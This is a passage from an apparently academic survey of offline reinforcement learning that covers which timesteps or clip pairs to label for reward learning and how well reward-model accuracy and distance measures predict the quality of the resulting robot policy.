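According to the theory behind PDS, only labels reduce the error in learned rewards, so a team that can label only a fixed number of timesteps has to choose which ones. *Which Rewards Matter?* (Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem reward selection. Given a logged dataset with no rewards and a budget of $B$ labels, the aim is to choose the $B$ states whose rewards lead to the policy with the highest return.

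Which timesteps are best to label depends on how the learner uses the labels. Chaudhari and colleagues give the labels directly to the policy learner and set all other rewards to zero, as UDS does, so each label changes the reward of only one state. The most useful labels then tend to be on states whose true reward is far from zero. In *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026) keep the labels and train a reward model on them. Each label then also changes the predicted rewards of similar states, and a label that the model could already predict is wasted.

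### The best labels when the rest are zero

Chaudhari and colleagues used ten simulated tasks. Four are simplified Atari games, and six are much smaller, such as a grid of two rooms joined by a doorway, with the goal in the far room. The logged data came from policies that took an expert's action about half the time and a random action otherwise.

On the small tasks, the researchers could search for the best set of states by training a policy on each possible set and measuring its true return. But with 50 states and 25 labels there are about $10^{14}$ sets, and at 2,000 evaluations a minute the search would take about 100,000 years (the paper says a million). A greedy search, which at each step adds the state that raises the return most, needs only 950 evaluations. It matched the exhaustive search on all six small tasks for every number of labels tested.

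Both searches require measuring a policy's true return, which a team with only a logged dataset can't do. Chaudhari and colleagues therefore also tested rules that don't require it. One samples states in proportion to how often they occur in the data, and another samples all states equally. A "guided" rule starts with frequently visited states and gradually moves to states that lead in one step to the state with the critic's highest current value estimate. The table gives average returns with 10% of states labelled.

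| Task | Best set | Guided | By frequency | Uniform | Best set with 90% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 8.0 |
| Tree | 17.1 | 8.0 | 6.1 | 5.7 | 17.8 |
| Two rooms | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 1.0 |

Labelling a well-chosen tenth of the states works nearly as well as labelling nine tenths, but none of the simple rules comes close to finding that tenth. No rule is best on every task. With half the states labelled, uniform choice scored 0.72 on the two-room task and the guided rule scored 0.17, probably because the recorded behaviour seldom reached the doorway and the goal. On the tree task, the guided rule scored higher than uniform choice until nearly every state had a label.

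The best sets had three kinds of state in common:

- They included the goal and other states along high-return routes. In the two rooms, the goal is the only state with a reward, so a single label there makes every filled-in zero correct. In the Atari-like games, fewer than 10% of states have a non-zero reward, so labelling only those is equivalent to labelling everything.
- When actions sometimes misfired, the best sets also covered states near the best route, which help the policy recover. In the tree task, 15% of moves go the wrong way.
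- Traps and other penalties received labels early. An unlabelled trap has a filled-in reward of zero, so the policy has no reason to avoid it.

Chaudhari and colleagues acknowledge that filling in zeros makes it more important to label penalties. UDS prescribes filling in the lowest possible reward, which is below zero in a task with penalties. Under that rule, an unlabelled trap would already look bad, but so would every other unlabelled state. Which rewards are important to label therefore depends partly on the filling rule.

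### Separating reward error from data error

Zhang and colleagues call their method Successor-Guided Uncertainty Reduction (SURE). It uses the cautious PDS reward, which is a prediction minus a margin for uncertainty. For tasks whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features $\phi(s,a)$, they prove that with high probability

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_b) \;\le\; \Gamma(\mathcal{D}) + \frac{2\alpha_b}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^*}\left[\sigma_b(s,a)^2\right]}.$$

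The left-hand side is the return lost by using $\pi_b$, the policy learned after $b$ labels, instead of the best policy $\pi^*$. The uncertainty $\sigma_b(s,a)$ is the square-root term in the PDS formula. The margin's width, $\alpha_b$, grows slowly with the number of labels. The average is over $d^*$, which measures how often the best policy visits each state-action pair. $\Gamma(\mathcal{D})$ is an error that depends on the logged transitions.

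The proof has three steps:

1. The cautious reward is never above the true reward and falls short of it by at most $2\alpha_b\sigma_b$. Scoring the best policy with cautious rewards therefore lowers its return by at most the uncertainty term.
2. With those rewards fixed, offline RL finds a policy whose cautious return is within $\Gamma(\mathcal{D})$ of the best possible.
3. The learned policy's true return is at least as high as its cautious return, so this last comparison adds no loss.

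Uncertainty about states that the best policy never visits adds nothing to the bound. This does not hold for ordinary predictions, because an overestimate in such a state could lead the learned policy there. A cautious reward can only be too low in those states, and avoiding them does no harm because the best policy avoids them too.

The two terms are less cleanly separated than they appear in the bound. The offline RL guarantee behind $\Gamma$ averages over the states visited by the best policy for the *estimated* reward, which changes as labels arrive. Zhang and colleagues replace that average with a maximum over the recorded pairs, arguing that pessimism keeps the learned policy within the data. But the average is over states visited by the best policy, which pessimism doesn't constrain. Taking the maximum over all possible pairs would repair the argument but loosen the bound. Labels can't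 add missing transitions in either case, so it makes sense to use them to reduce uncertainty in the states the best policy visits.

### Successor features

Nobody knows where the best policy goes before training it. SURE substitutes an estimate of which recorded transitions lead towards states that currently look valuable. It makes this estimate with successor features, which add up the features an agent can expect to encounter from now on, with later ones discounted:

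$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\phi(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\,\phi(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2\phi(s_2,a_2) + \dots\right],$$

starting from $s_0 = s$ and $a_0 = a$.

Suppose there are three features, one each for a corridor, a doorway and a goal, and each feature is 1 in its own place and 0 elsewhere. The policy moves from the corridor to the doorway and then to the goal, where the episode ends. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the successor features of the corridor are (1, 0.9, 0.81) and those of the doorway are (0, 1, 0.9). The last number is larger the sooner the policy reaches the goal. It would be 0 in a closed side room that the policy never leaves.

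Successor features describe movement and contain no rewards. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, applying the same weights to the successor features gives the critic's value. For example, with a reward of 1 at the goal, the corridor has a value of 0.81.

SURE can therefore estimate them from unlabelled transitions. It fits a matrix $M$ that predicts the next features from the current ones, so $M\phi$ is the prediction one step ahead and $M^2\phi$ two steps ahead. The discounted sum over all steps is $\psi = (I - \gamma M)^{-1}\phi$.

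### Reachability times uncertainty

Each round of SURE has six steps:

1. Fit the cautious reward to the labels collected so far.
2. Run offline RL on the whole dataset to get a policy and a critic.
3. Take the recorded transitions with the highest critic values as targets. The experiments used between 5 and 64.
4. Multiply each unlabelled transition's successor features by the features of each target and average the results. A high average means that the current policy tends to go from this transition towards the targets.
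5. Set negative averages to zero and rescale the rest to sum to 1. Then combine them, with a weight of 90%, with the distribution of the recorded data, with a weight of 10%. The result is the reachability $\rho$. The 10% share is a safeguard for early rounds, when the critic may be wrong about which states are valuable.
6. Ask for labels on the transitions with the highest scores,

$$\text{score}(s,a) = \rho(s,a)\,\frac{\sigma(s,a)^2}{1+\sigma(s,a)^2}.$$

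For example, suppose a robot has three candidate places for its next label. If each place has its own feature and the regularisation constant is 1, a place with $n$ labels has $\sigma^2 = 1/(n+1)$.

| Candidate | Labels so far | Reachability $\rho$ | $\sigma^2$ | $\sigma^2/(1+\sigma^2)$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end | 0 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.025 |
| Beside the goal | 19 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.029 |
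| Doorway | 1 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.117 |

The doorway has the highest product of uncertainty and reachability, so it is selected for labeling. Selecting by uncertainty alone would favor the dead end, which a good policy hardly ever enters. If reachability were the only criterion, the label would go to the place beside the goal, where a twentieth label would add almost nothing.

The bound supports this choice. Zhang and colleagues derive exactly how much one label reduces the average squared uncertainty. In this simple case, the reduction is $\rho\,\sigma^4/(1+\sigma^2)$ if the best policy visits the three places in proportion to $\rho$. A label reduces the average by 0.058 at the doorway, 0.025 at the dead end, and 0.001 at the place beside the goal.

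However, SURE's score contains $\sigma^2$ where the exact gain contains $\sigma^4$, so it gives too little weight to uncertainty. If reachability stayed the same, the exact rule would take two labels at the doorway and then try the dead end, while SURE would take ten at the doorway and then return to the goal. Zhang and colleagues adopted the shortcut to save computation, but by their analysis the exact rule adds only one matrix calculation per round. With millions of candidates, that is small compared with the computation both rules share.

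The difference had no effect in the first experiment, which used small artificial tasks built to satisfy the theory's assumptions. With 48 states and 4,096 logged transitions, SURE and the exact rule each needed 12 labels to reach 95% of the return from full labelling, averaged over 30 runs, while uniform choice needed 132.

### How many labels SURE needs

The other four tasks don't satisfy those assumptions, and their features have to be learned. They are a two-room task, two mazes from the D4RL benchmark, and HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose data is the full training history of a moderately good agent. Zhang and colleagues ran each method 50 times per task. Each run started with labels for 64 randomly chosen timesteps, which counted towards the budget, and then added labels 64 at a time. They trained the policies with IQL.

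In the two rooms, SURE reached 95% of the full-label return after labelling 3.17% of the states, or at most about 480. The table gives the figures for the other tasks, with label counts estimated from the size of each dataset.

| Task | Logged transitions | SURE | Best alternative | Uniform choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 2 million | 0.20% (4,000) | 0.32% (6,400) | 2.25% (45,000) |
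| Large maze | 4 million | 0.15% (6,000) | 0.64% (26,000) | 2.88% (115,000) |
| HalfCheetah | 200,000 | 0.71% (1,400) | 2.49% (5,000) | 7.06% (14,000) |

The percentages look tiny because the datasets are large. In absolute terms, the budgets run from hundreds of labels to thousands.

The best alternative in the mazes was information-directed reward learning, an older online method that the researchers adapted to logged data. It selects the labels most likely to reveal which of several promising policies has the highest return. It did poorly on HalfCheetah, where the best alternative was selecting by uncertainty alone.

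Combining the two signals helped most in the large maze. Reaching the 95% level there took 0.15% of the labels with the product of reachability and uncertainty. It took 2.51% with reachability alone and 2.79% with uncertainty alone, hardly better than uniform choice. The guided rule of Chaudhari and colleagues, which looks only one step ahead, took 3.28%.

On HalfCheetah, SURE's advantage over uniform choice depends on the target return. SURE needed about 600 labels to reach 80% of the full-label return and uniform choice needed about 720, so careful selection reduced the number of labels needed only slightly until the policy was already fairly good. The dataset is also a weak test of reward labels. Shin and colleagues trained policies on the same kind of data with advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which, like IQL, learns by weighted imitation of recorded actions. With a constant reward,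 their policies reached 95% of the return they achieved with true rewards. In the medium maze, the figure was only 23%, so the maze results are better evidence that SURE finds useful labels.

The benefit also appears with algorithms other than IQL. Zhang and colleagues repeated the medium maze and HalfCheetah experiments with CQL and with TD3+BC, which adds a cloning term to a standard online method. They measured the labels needed to reach 90% of each algorithm's full-label return. SURE needed 0.14% to 0.16% in the maze, compared with 1.92% to 2.00% for uniform choice. On HalfCheetah, it needed 0.52% to 0.55%, compared with 2.36% to 2.44%.

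SURE saves labels but uses more computation, because it trains a new policy in every round. Collecting 6,000 labels in batches of 64 takes about 93 rounds. In the large maze, SURE reached the 90% level with a thirtieth of the labels that uniform choice needed, but used about 20 times as much computation. That is worthwhile if people provide the labels, although they would have to wait for training to finish between batches.

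### People label stretches of video

In all these experiments, a label is the simulator's exact reward for one transition, and the algorithm can request labels for transitions anywhere in the dataset. A human labeler would have to find the moment in the recording, watch enough to understand it, and judge it. At the 1.66 seconds per timestep measured in the car-racing game, 6,000 labels would take almost three hours, and jumping between recordings would probably add to that.

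With reward sketching, consecutive frames take far less time to label than frames chosen separately. An annotator using Cabi and colleagues' interface can label a 200-frame episode in about a minute, so 6,000 frames from 30 episodes take half an hour. Neighbouring frames are much less informative than the same number chosen separately, however. It may therefore make sense to select whole episodes or clips, scoring each by the total value of its frames divided by the time needed to label them. Zhang and colleagues did not test this kind of selection. SURE has a related problem, since it doesn't update its scores within a batch of 64 and may choose many nearly identical transitions.

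Human errors could also weaken the method. Its uncertainty formula treats every label as equally reliable, but people may also struggle to judge the states where a reward model is uncertain, such as when a gripper hides the block it holds. In the racing study, ambiguous clips led annotators to skip queries. An algorithm that selects uncertain states could use much of its labeling budget on such cases. The label counts also exclude any labels needed to check the finished reward model.

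### Choosing which clips to compare

Preference labels already apply to video clips, and a team can also actively choose which clips to compare. Shin and colleagues train seven reward models on the same labels, each from different random starting values. They draw many random pairs of clips from the logged dataset and compute which clip each model rates higher. If a fraction $p$ of the models rates one clip higher, the disagreement is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.245 for a four-to-three split and 0 when all seven agree. A person then compares the pair with the highest disagreement, and the team retrains the models with the new label included.

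In two mazes, the researchers began with 5 random pairs and added one selected pair per round, for a total of 10 to 15. For HalfCheetah, they began with 50 pairs and added 10 per round, reaching 200 after 15 rounds. They took the answers from the simulator's hidden reward and trained the policies with AWR. Scores in the table are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and a policy trained on the true reward gets 100.

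| Task | Random pairs | Highest disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78 | 94 |
| Medium maze | 72 | 86 |
| HalfCheetah, random data | 96 | 114 |
| Robot in a kitchen | 80 | 105 |
| Merging traffic | 110 | 89 |

Disagreement was the best selection rule overall and beat random choice on four of the five tasks. The paper's conclusion claims all five, but random pairs scored higher on merging traffic in its results. Each score averages only three runs, and some of the gaps are unreliable. With an average that gives less weight to extreme runs, the lead in the medium maze shrinks to less than one point.

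The choice of offline RL algorithm also matters more here than it did for SURE. When Shin and colleagues replaced AWR with CQL, selecting queries by disagreement among the seven models scored lower than selecting them at random, with 55 against 87 in the small maze and 33 against 41 in the medium one. They suggest that query selection and policy learning interact in complex ways.

Another weakness of votes is that they can split when two clips are almost equally good and each model scores them only slightly differently. Comparing such clips provides little information, and people often disagree about which is better. Shin and colleagues also tried information gain, which discounts pairs that each model scores as close, but on average it didn't clearly beat disagreement. For language models, *Active Reward Modeling* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) recommends comparing answers that differ moderately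 in reward while covering a wide range of possible answers.

Unlike SURE, selecting timesteps by disagreement doesn't account for where a good policy would go. But relying on the policy alone can also cause problems. In *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset for Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Heo and colleagues (2026) report that choosing queries to match the current policy can make the guidance too local, so that the reward model overfits early answers and overestimates rewards. They address this by selectively resetting the reward model and critic during training.

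Shin and colleagues found no clear benefit from active selection when real people provided the labels. Six volunteers each compared 100 random pairs from the medium maze, and reward models were then trained on 15 of each person's answers. The average score was 119.8 when the answers were chosen at random and 117.3 when they were chosen by disagreement, compared with 134.6 for the true reward. Pooling all 600 answers before choosing 15 raised the scores to 122.5 for random selection and 122.6 for disagreement. The researchers attribute the lack of benefit to the small pools, since active selection helps more when it can search a whole dataset.

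Fifteen comparisons are far fewer than the 1,000 timestep labels that SURE needed to reach 80% of the full-label return in the medium maze, but the two experiments used different rewards. Shin and colleagues' reward rises smoothly as the robot approaches the goal, so almost any pair of clips gives some information about the goal's position. Zhang and colleagues reward the robot only for reaching the goal, so every label from elsewhere in the maze is zero.

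## How well reward accuracy predicts policy quality

In experiments, reward models that score higher on held-out labelled episodes tend to produce policies with higher returns, a correlation that is useful but loose. Theoretical guarantees of this link hold only under conditions that logged data rarely meet. This limits how well a team can use held-out scores to choose among several reward models before running the robot.

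### Scoring a reward model as a classifier

When the ground-truth reward is 0 or 1, a reward model classifies timesteps, and the simplest measure is accuracy, the share it classifies correctly. Accuracy is misleading when success is rare. In the arm tasks of Konyushkova and colleagues, an episode can last 400 timesteps, with the task solved in only the last 20. A model that always predicts failure classifies 95% of those timesteps correctly but gives the policy nothing to learn from.

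Precision is the share of predicted successes that are real, and recall is the share of real successes that the model finds. The F-score combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$. Here are four imaginary models on such an episode:

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts failure | 95% | undefined | 0% | 0 |
| Always predicts success | 5% | 5% | 100% | 0.10 |
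| Finds all 20 successes and adds 20 false ones | 95% | 50% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Finds 10 successes and adds no false ones | 97.5% | 100% | 50% | 0.67 |

The last two models have the same F-score but could produce very different policies. If one model's false successes are moments when the arm hovers above its target, a policy can collect reward by hovering. The other model misses half the successes but rewards only solving the task. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026), which trains robot policies on learned rewards, likewise says that precision has to be high so that false successes don't misdirect training, while recall only has to be high enough to give a useful signal.

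These measures depend on a threshold, usually 0.5, although the critic learns from the raw scores. The area under the precision-recall curve doesn't depend on a single threshold, because the curve plots precision against recall as the threshold falls from 1 to 0. Random scores give an area of about 0.05, the share of successes in this example, and perfect scores give 1.

A similar measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. It penalizes a few badly overrated failures less than the area under the precision-recall curve does. If a model ranks 19 failures above all 20 successes and the other 361 failures below them, its AUROC is 0.95, but its area under the precision-recall curve is only about 0.33. Those 19 failures have the highest rewards in the episode, so they could greatly affect a policy.

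### When small errors are safe

Suppose every predicted reward is within $\epsilon$ of the truth, for all states and actions and not only the recorded ones. Over an episode the discounted errors add up to at most $\epsilon(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots) = \epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The return $\hat J$ that the model predicts for a policy is therefore within that distance of its true return $J$. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for the ground-truth reward and $\hat\pi$ the best for the learned one. Then

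$$J(\pi^*) \le \hat J(\pi^*) + \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} \le \hat J(\hat\pi) + \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} \le J(\hat\pi) + \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The middle step holds because no policy has a higher predicted return than $\hat\pi$, so the regret (the return lost by optimising the wrong reward) is at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. For $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this bound is 2, compared with a return of 100 for a policy that gets a reward of 1 at every step. The bound can't be improved. If a robot can stay in one of two places with true rewards of 0.51 and 0.49, and the model predicts 0.50 for both, the robot may pick the worse place and lose 0.02 per step, or 2 in all.

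A loss of 2 in 100 can be serious, because few robot tasks give a reward at every step. If the arm solves its task at timestep 200 and the episode ends 20 timesteps later, the discounted return is only about 2.4, and a loss of 2 would be most of it. The premise is also hard to meet, because a classifier that confidently mistakes even one failure for a success has a largest error near 1. The bound is then about 200, which is uninformative because the return cannot exceed 100.

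### Why a low average error promises little

Teams measure the average reward error on recorded states because they cannot find the largest error over all states from a validation set. A reward with a tiny average error can still lead to a very bad policy, and a large average error can be harmless.

The harmless kind comes from potential-based shaping, introduced in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999). This method adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for every step from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$, called the potential, can be any function of the state. For example, a robot moves between a corridor and a doorway and receives a reward of 1 for entering the goal, which ends the episode. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the potential is 5 in the corridor, 2 in the doorway and 0 at the goal.

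| Move | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wait in the corridor | 0 | −0.5 |
| Corridor to doorway | 0 | −3.2 |
| Wait in the doorway | 0 | −0.2 |
| Doorway to corridor | 0 | 2.5 |
| Doorway to goal | 1 | −1 |

Shaping makes every reward wrong and appears to penalize moves toward the goal and favor moves away from it, but it lowers the return from the corridor by exactly 5, the corridor's potential, whether the policy walks to the goal or waits forever. Walking now returns $-3.2 + 0.9 \times (-1) = -4.1$ instead of 0.9, and waiting returns $-0.5/(1-0.9) = -5$ instead of 0. Each step adds the discounted potential of the next state and the following step subtracts it again, so only the starting potential remains. No policy can gain by repeating moves around a loop, although *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single moves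 can still carry positive shaping rewards, as the move back to the corridor does here.

The cancellation fails if the episode ends in a state with a non-zero potential, because no later step subtracts that potential. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore requires a potential of zero in all terminal states. If the goal had a potential of −2, walking there would return −5.72, and waiting in the corridor would become the better choice.

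Ng and colleagues also proved that shaping is the only change, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, that is sure to leave the best policy unchanged when nothing is known about the environment.

All of this concerns the best possible policy, which an offline learner may not find. *TROFI* (2025) rescaled the true reward on a HalfCheetah dataset and obtained a better offline policy, even though the rescaling does not change which policy is best. The paper attributes the improvement to the critic being able to learn the rescaled values more easily.

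A rare reward error can ruin a policy. Suppose a reward model is exactly right except in one state, where it predicts 1 instead of 0. That state accounts for 10 of a million recorded timesteps, so the average error is 0.00001 and the accuracy is 99.999%. If the robot can reach this state sooner than the goal and stay there, the best policy for the learned reward will do so, and its true return will be zero.

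Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, prove a bound that contains the missing condition:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{2K}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\left|\hat r - r\right|.$$

The average is over the data distribution $\mathcal D$. $K$ is large enough that, at any time step, both $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$ are at most $K$ times as likely to make a given transition as $\mathcal D$ is to contain it. In the example, $\hat\pi$ ends up in a state that makes up 1/100,000 of the data, so $K$ is at least 100,000. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is then at least 200, twice the largest possible return.

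A low average error guarantees low regret only if the error threshold is chosen for a particular dataset. If every possible transition has a share of at least $p$ in that dataset, $K$ is at most $1/p$, and an average error below $p(1-\gamma)L/2$ keeps the regret below $L$. For $p = 0.00001$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $L = 2$, this bound requires an average error below one ten-millionth. But if a team sets the threshold before it knows the dataset, some dataset will contain the fatal state so rarely that the model passes.

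Lukas Fluri and colleagues argue in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) that low training error in a reward model does not guarantee low regret in the resulting policy. *CriticHack* cites the paper to explain why accurate robot reward models can still mislead a policy. The paper's bounds assume that training finds the best policy for the learned reward, however far that policy is from the data, so an offline learner that stays close to its data is less exposed than the bounds suggest.

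### Distances between reward functions

Average error penalises harmless shaping, so Gleave and colleagues designed a distance that ignores it. They call it the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. The calculation has two steps:

1. Replace each reward function $R$ by a canonical version. Let $m(x)$ be the average reward for leaving state $x$ when the action and the next state are both random, and let $\bar m$ be the average of $m$ over random states. The canonical reward is
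$$C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\,\bar m.$$
Any shaping in the first term cancels against the others.
2. Compute the correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$.

Two rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling have a distance of 0. The distance is about 0.71 for unrelated rewards and 1 for exactly opposite ones. A low distance also limits regret, but the bound includes the same factor $K$ as before.

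For a reward that depends only on the state reached, EPIC's first step only subtracts a constant. The EPIC distance then depends only on the ordinary correlation between predicted and true rewards, as *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows for tasks with a goal state. The reward models for the Jaco arm are of this kind, so EPIC adds little to ordinary correlation there. The two imaginary models with an F-score of 0.67 both have an EPIC distance of 0.39, although one of them rewards hovering.

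Gleave and colleagues tested the distance on a simulated point that must move around a wall to a goal. They trained policies online on several rewards and measured each policy's true return. Policies trained on the ground-truth reward had a return of −5.2. The distances below use transitions from either random behaviour alone or a mixture of random and expert behaviour.

| Reward | Distance (random) | Distance (mixed) | True return |
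|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

The distance predicted the return well for the four learned rewards. The researchers designed the last reward, Mirage, to make that prediction fail. Mirage equals the true reward except near one remote state, where it is higher than at the goal. Random behaviour seldom reaches that state, so Mirage appears more accurate than any learned reward on random data, and the flaw is even harder to detect on expert data. Only the mixture reveals it, because the expert moves the point around the wall and random actions then carry it towards the remote state. A logged dataset of mostly competent episodes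 would also fail to reveal the flaw.

The two rewards learned from demonstrations were each trained alongside a policy. Those policies did well, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1, but new policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards failed. The rewards were evidently adequate for the states the first policies visited but poor elsewhere.

### The correlation study on the simulated arm

Konyushkova and colleagues ran the test closest to an offline team's situation. They trained many reward models, varying settings such as the learning rate, the type of regularisation in ORIL and the cut-off $t_0$ in time-guided reward. They scored each model on annotated episodes, trained policies on its rewards with CRR, and compared the scores with the policies' final returns on the box and insertion tasks.

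The researchers evaluated the learned rewards by precision, F-score and the area under the precision-recall curve, computed over timesteps. Accuracy and recall had failed in early trials because successes were so rare, and the loss on held-out data would have measured agreement with synthetic labels that are partly wrong.

All three scores correlated with the policy's return, but the researchers describe the dependency as "not very strong" and found it hard to tell in advance which model would do best. Very high scores reliably predicted good policies, and sup-and-flat, which combines a few timestep labels with flat zeros, had the highest scores. Lower scores were much less predictive. On insertion, some ORIL models scored poorly on all three measures but still trained useful policies.

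A high score is therefore good evidence that a reward model will work, but a low score is only weak evidence that it won't, so a team that discards every low-scoring model will lose some that would have worked. Even this modest correlation may overstate how useful the scores are for choosing a model, because it covers models from several methods. If sup-and-flat has both the best scores and the best policies, that alone produces a correlation, even if the scores can't show which of two sup-and-flat models with different learning rates will give the better policy.

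The validation score also doesn't account for which algorithm uses the rewards. D4PG failed with learned rewards but had reached reasonable returns on two of the four tasks with the true rewards, so its failure came from the combination of the algorithm and the reward errors. A validation score that is high enough for one algorithm may be too low for another.

### What it costs to choose a model

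These scores require timestep labels of their own, on episodes drawn from the unlabelled data.

| Task | Labelled episodes for training sup-and-flat | Labelled episodes for validation |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 28 | 89 |
| Insertion | 16 | 101 |
| Sliding | 19 | 76 |
| Stacking a banana | 47 | 59 |

Across the four tasks, 325 labelled episodes were used for validation and 110 for training. If each episode took a minute to label, a person would spend almost five and a half hours on the validation set and nearly two hours on the training set. This time is easy to overlook because the simulator supplied the labels in the experiment.

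Even 101 validation episodes are too few to tell similar models apart. About 40% of the insertion episodes succeeded, so around 40 of the 101 would be successes. If a model recognises the success in 80% of those, the standard error is about six percentage points, and another model that scores 85% may be no better. Counting timesteps instead of episodes doesn't help much, because the 20 successful frames of one episode look nearly the same.

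Using more labels for validation than for training may still make sense, because sup-and-flat did about equally well with up to eight times as many training labels. The validation episodes also include failures, which the demonstrations lack. A team could train on most of these episodes, validate on the rest, and rotate which ones are held out.

Refinement with TGR-i can also save labels, because it brings the weaker policies closer to the best and so makes the choice of model matter less.

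### Estimating a policy's return from the log

Konyushkova and colleagues also point to offline policy evaluation, which estimates a finished policy's return from logged data without running the policy. This would test the reward model and the algorithm together. One approach fits a critic to the finished policy and uses the critic's value at the start of an episode as the estimate. Another weights each recorded episode by how much more or less likely the finished policy is to take the recorded actions than the policy that generated them. An episode's weight is the product of these ratios over all its actions, so if the finished policy is 5% more likely to take each of 400 actions, the weight is about 300 million, and the estimate depends on a handful of episodes.

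Missing rewards also make it harder to evaluate policies. Suppose one policy stacks the block, with a true return of 20 and a predicted return of 16, while another hovers, with a true return of 0 and a predicted return of 18. An evaluation that uses the learned reward will rank the hovering policy higher, even if it accurately predicts which states each policy visits. The evaluation therefore needs rewards that are independent of the reward model being tested. The annotated validation episodes are the obvious source, but there are only 59 to 101 per task, so reweighting them would give very noisy estimates of a policy's return.

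The accuracy of such estimates varies widely even when the objective is known. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) compared offline estimates with true performance for four methods and seven kinds of objective in a small artificial environment. The average rank correlation ranged from 0.48 to 0.99 across methods. When the objective was to explore as widely as possible, the correlation was 0.01 for one method and 1.00 for another. The classifier that Xu and colleagues trained for weighted cloning is a more practical precedent, since it ranked simulated policies almost correctly without rewards.

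### Evidence from newer robot reward models

Lee and colleagues found a stronger correlation between reward accuracy and policy quality than the Jaco study suggests. Before building their general reward model, they trained smaller ones to score simulated manipulation episodes from 1 to 5. They saved copies at several stages of training and measured each copy's average error on held-out episodes. They then used each copy to train policies online on three tasks, and found a correlation of 0.83 between the copies' accuracy and the policies' final performance.

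That figure probably overstates how well accuracy can separate serious candidates. The copies ranged from an untrained model to a fully trained one, and a wide range makes any correlation look stronger. The same experiments show that policy quality depends on more than accuracy. Policies trained on learned progress scores did nearly as well as those trained on the true binary reward, but policies trained on a learned version of that binary reward did much worse.

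*CriticHack* gives the clearest case of a good score that hides a bad reward. On its drawer task, where training on Robometer's rewards increased wrong-drawer failures along with successes, Robometer's AUROC on the starting policy's episodes was 0.85, which looks reassuring. Against wrong-drawer failures alone it was 0.54, hardly better than a coin toss. The overall figure is a weighted average,

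$$A = \lambda A_{\text{wrong}} + (1-\lambda)A_{\text{other}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of failures that involve the wrong drawer. Here that share was about 17%, and Robometer recognised the other failures easily, so $0.17 \times 0.54 + 0.83 \times 0.91 \approx 0.85$. The failures that mattered most for training had little influence on the score.

The paper proposes a different check, based on how the policy's own episodes score. Mild optimisation makes a type of outcome more common if its average reward exceeds that of the episodes it can replace. On the drawer task, successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, against 0.32 for all episodes, so the rule predicts that both will increase. The rule's predictions were correct in all nine of the paper's training studies, and the researchers made seven of them before training. In one of three arrangements of a stacking task, the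 rule predicted more stacks of the wrong cube, and these rose from 20% to 69% of attempts, while in the other two arrangements they disappeared.

The effect also appeared on a real robot arm. In 120 trials per reward, policies trained in simulation on Robometer's rewards opened the wrong drawer 24% of the time, compared with 10% for policies trained on the true reward.

All this training was online, but the check should also work on logged data, because weighted cloning too increases the share of behaviour that scores above average. A team could label a few hundred logged episodes by type of failure and see which types the reward model scores above the log's average. This would show which mistakes the policy is likely to copy, which a single accuracy figure can't show.

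Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 reward models and general-purpose models on 1,117 videos of real robots, with human labels for when the task advanced and when it slipped back. In one test, the models had to classify progress between two moments as rising or falling. The reported figures imply that about 90% of the scored changes were rises, so always answering "rising" would be about 90% accurate. The highest accuracy among the 27 models was lower, at 86.5%, and the best F-score for detecting falls was only 0.37.

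The same models were much better at judging whole episodes. RoboReward's smaller model detected only 4% of the falls, but the tenth of episodes that RoboReward ranked highest had about twice the share of complete successes found in a random sample. A team could use such a model to select episodes for cloning, but a critic learns from the reward at every timestep, so it needs a model that can also detect events such as falls. Liang, Lin and colleagues conclude that how accurate a reward model must be depends on the decision it is used to make.

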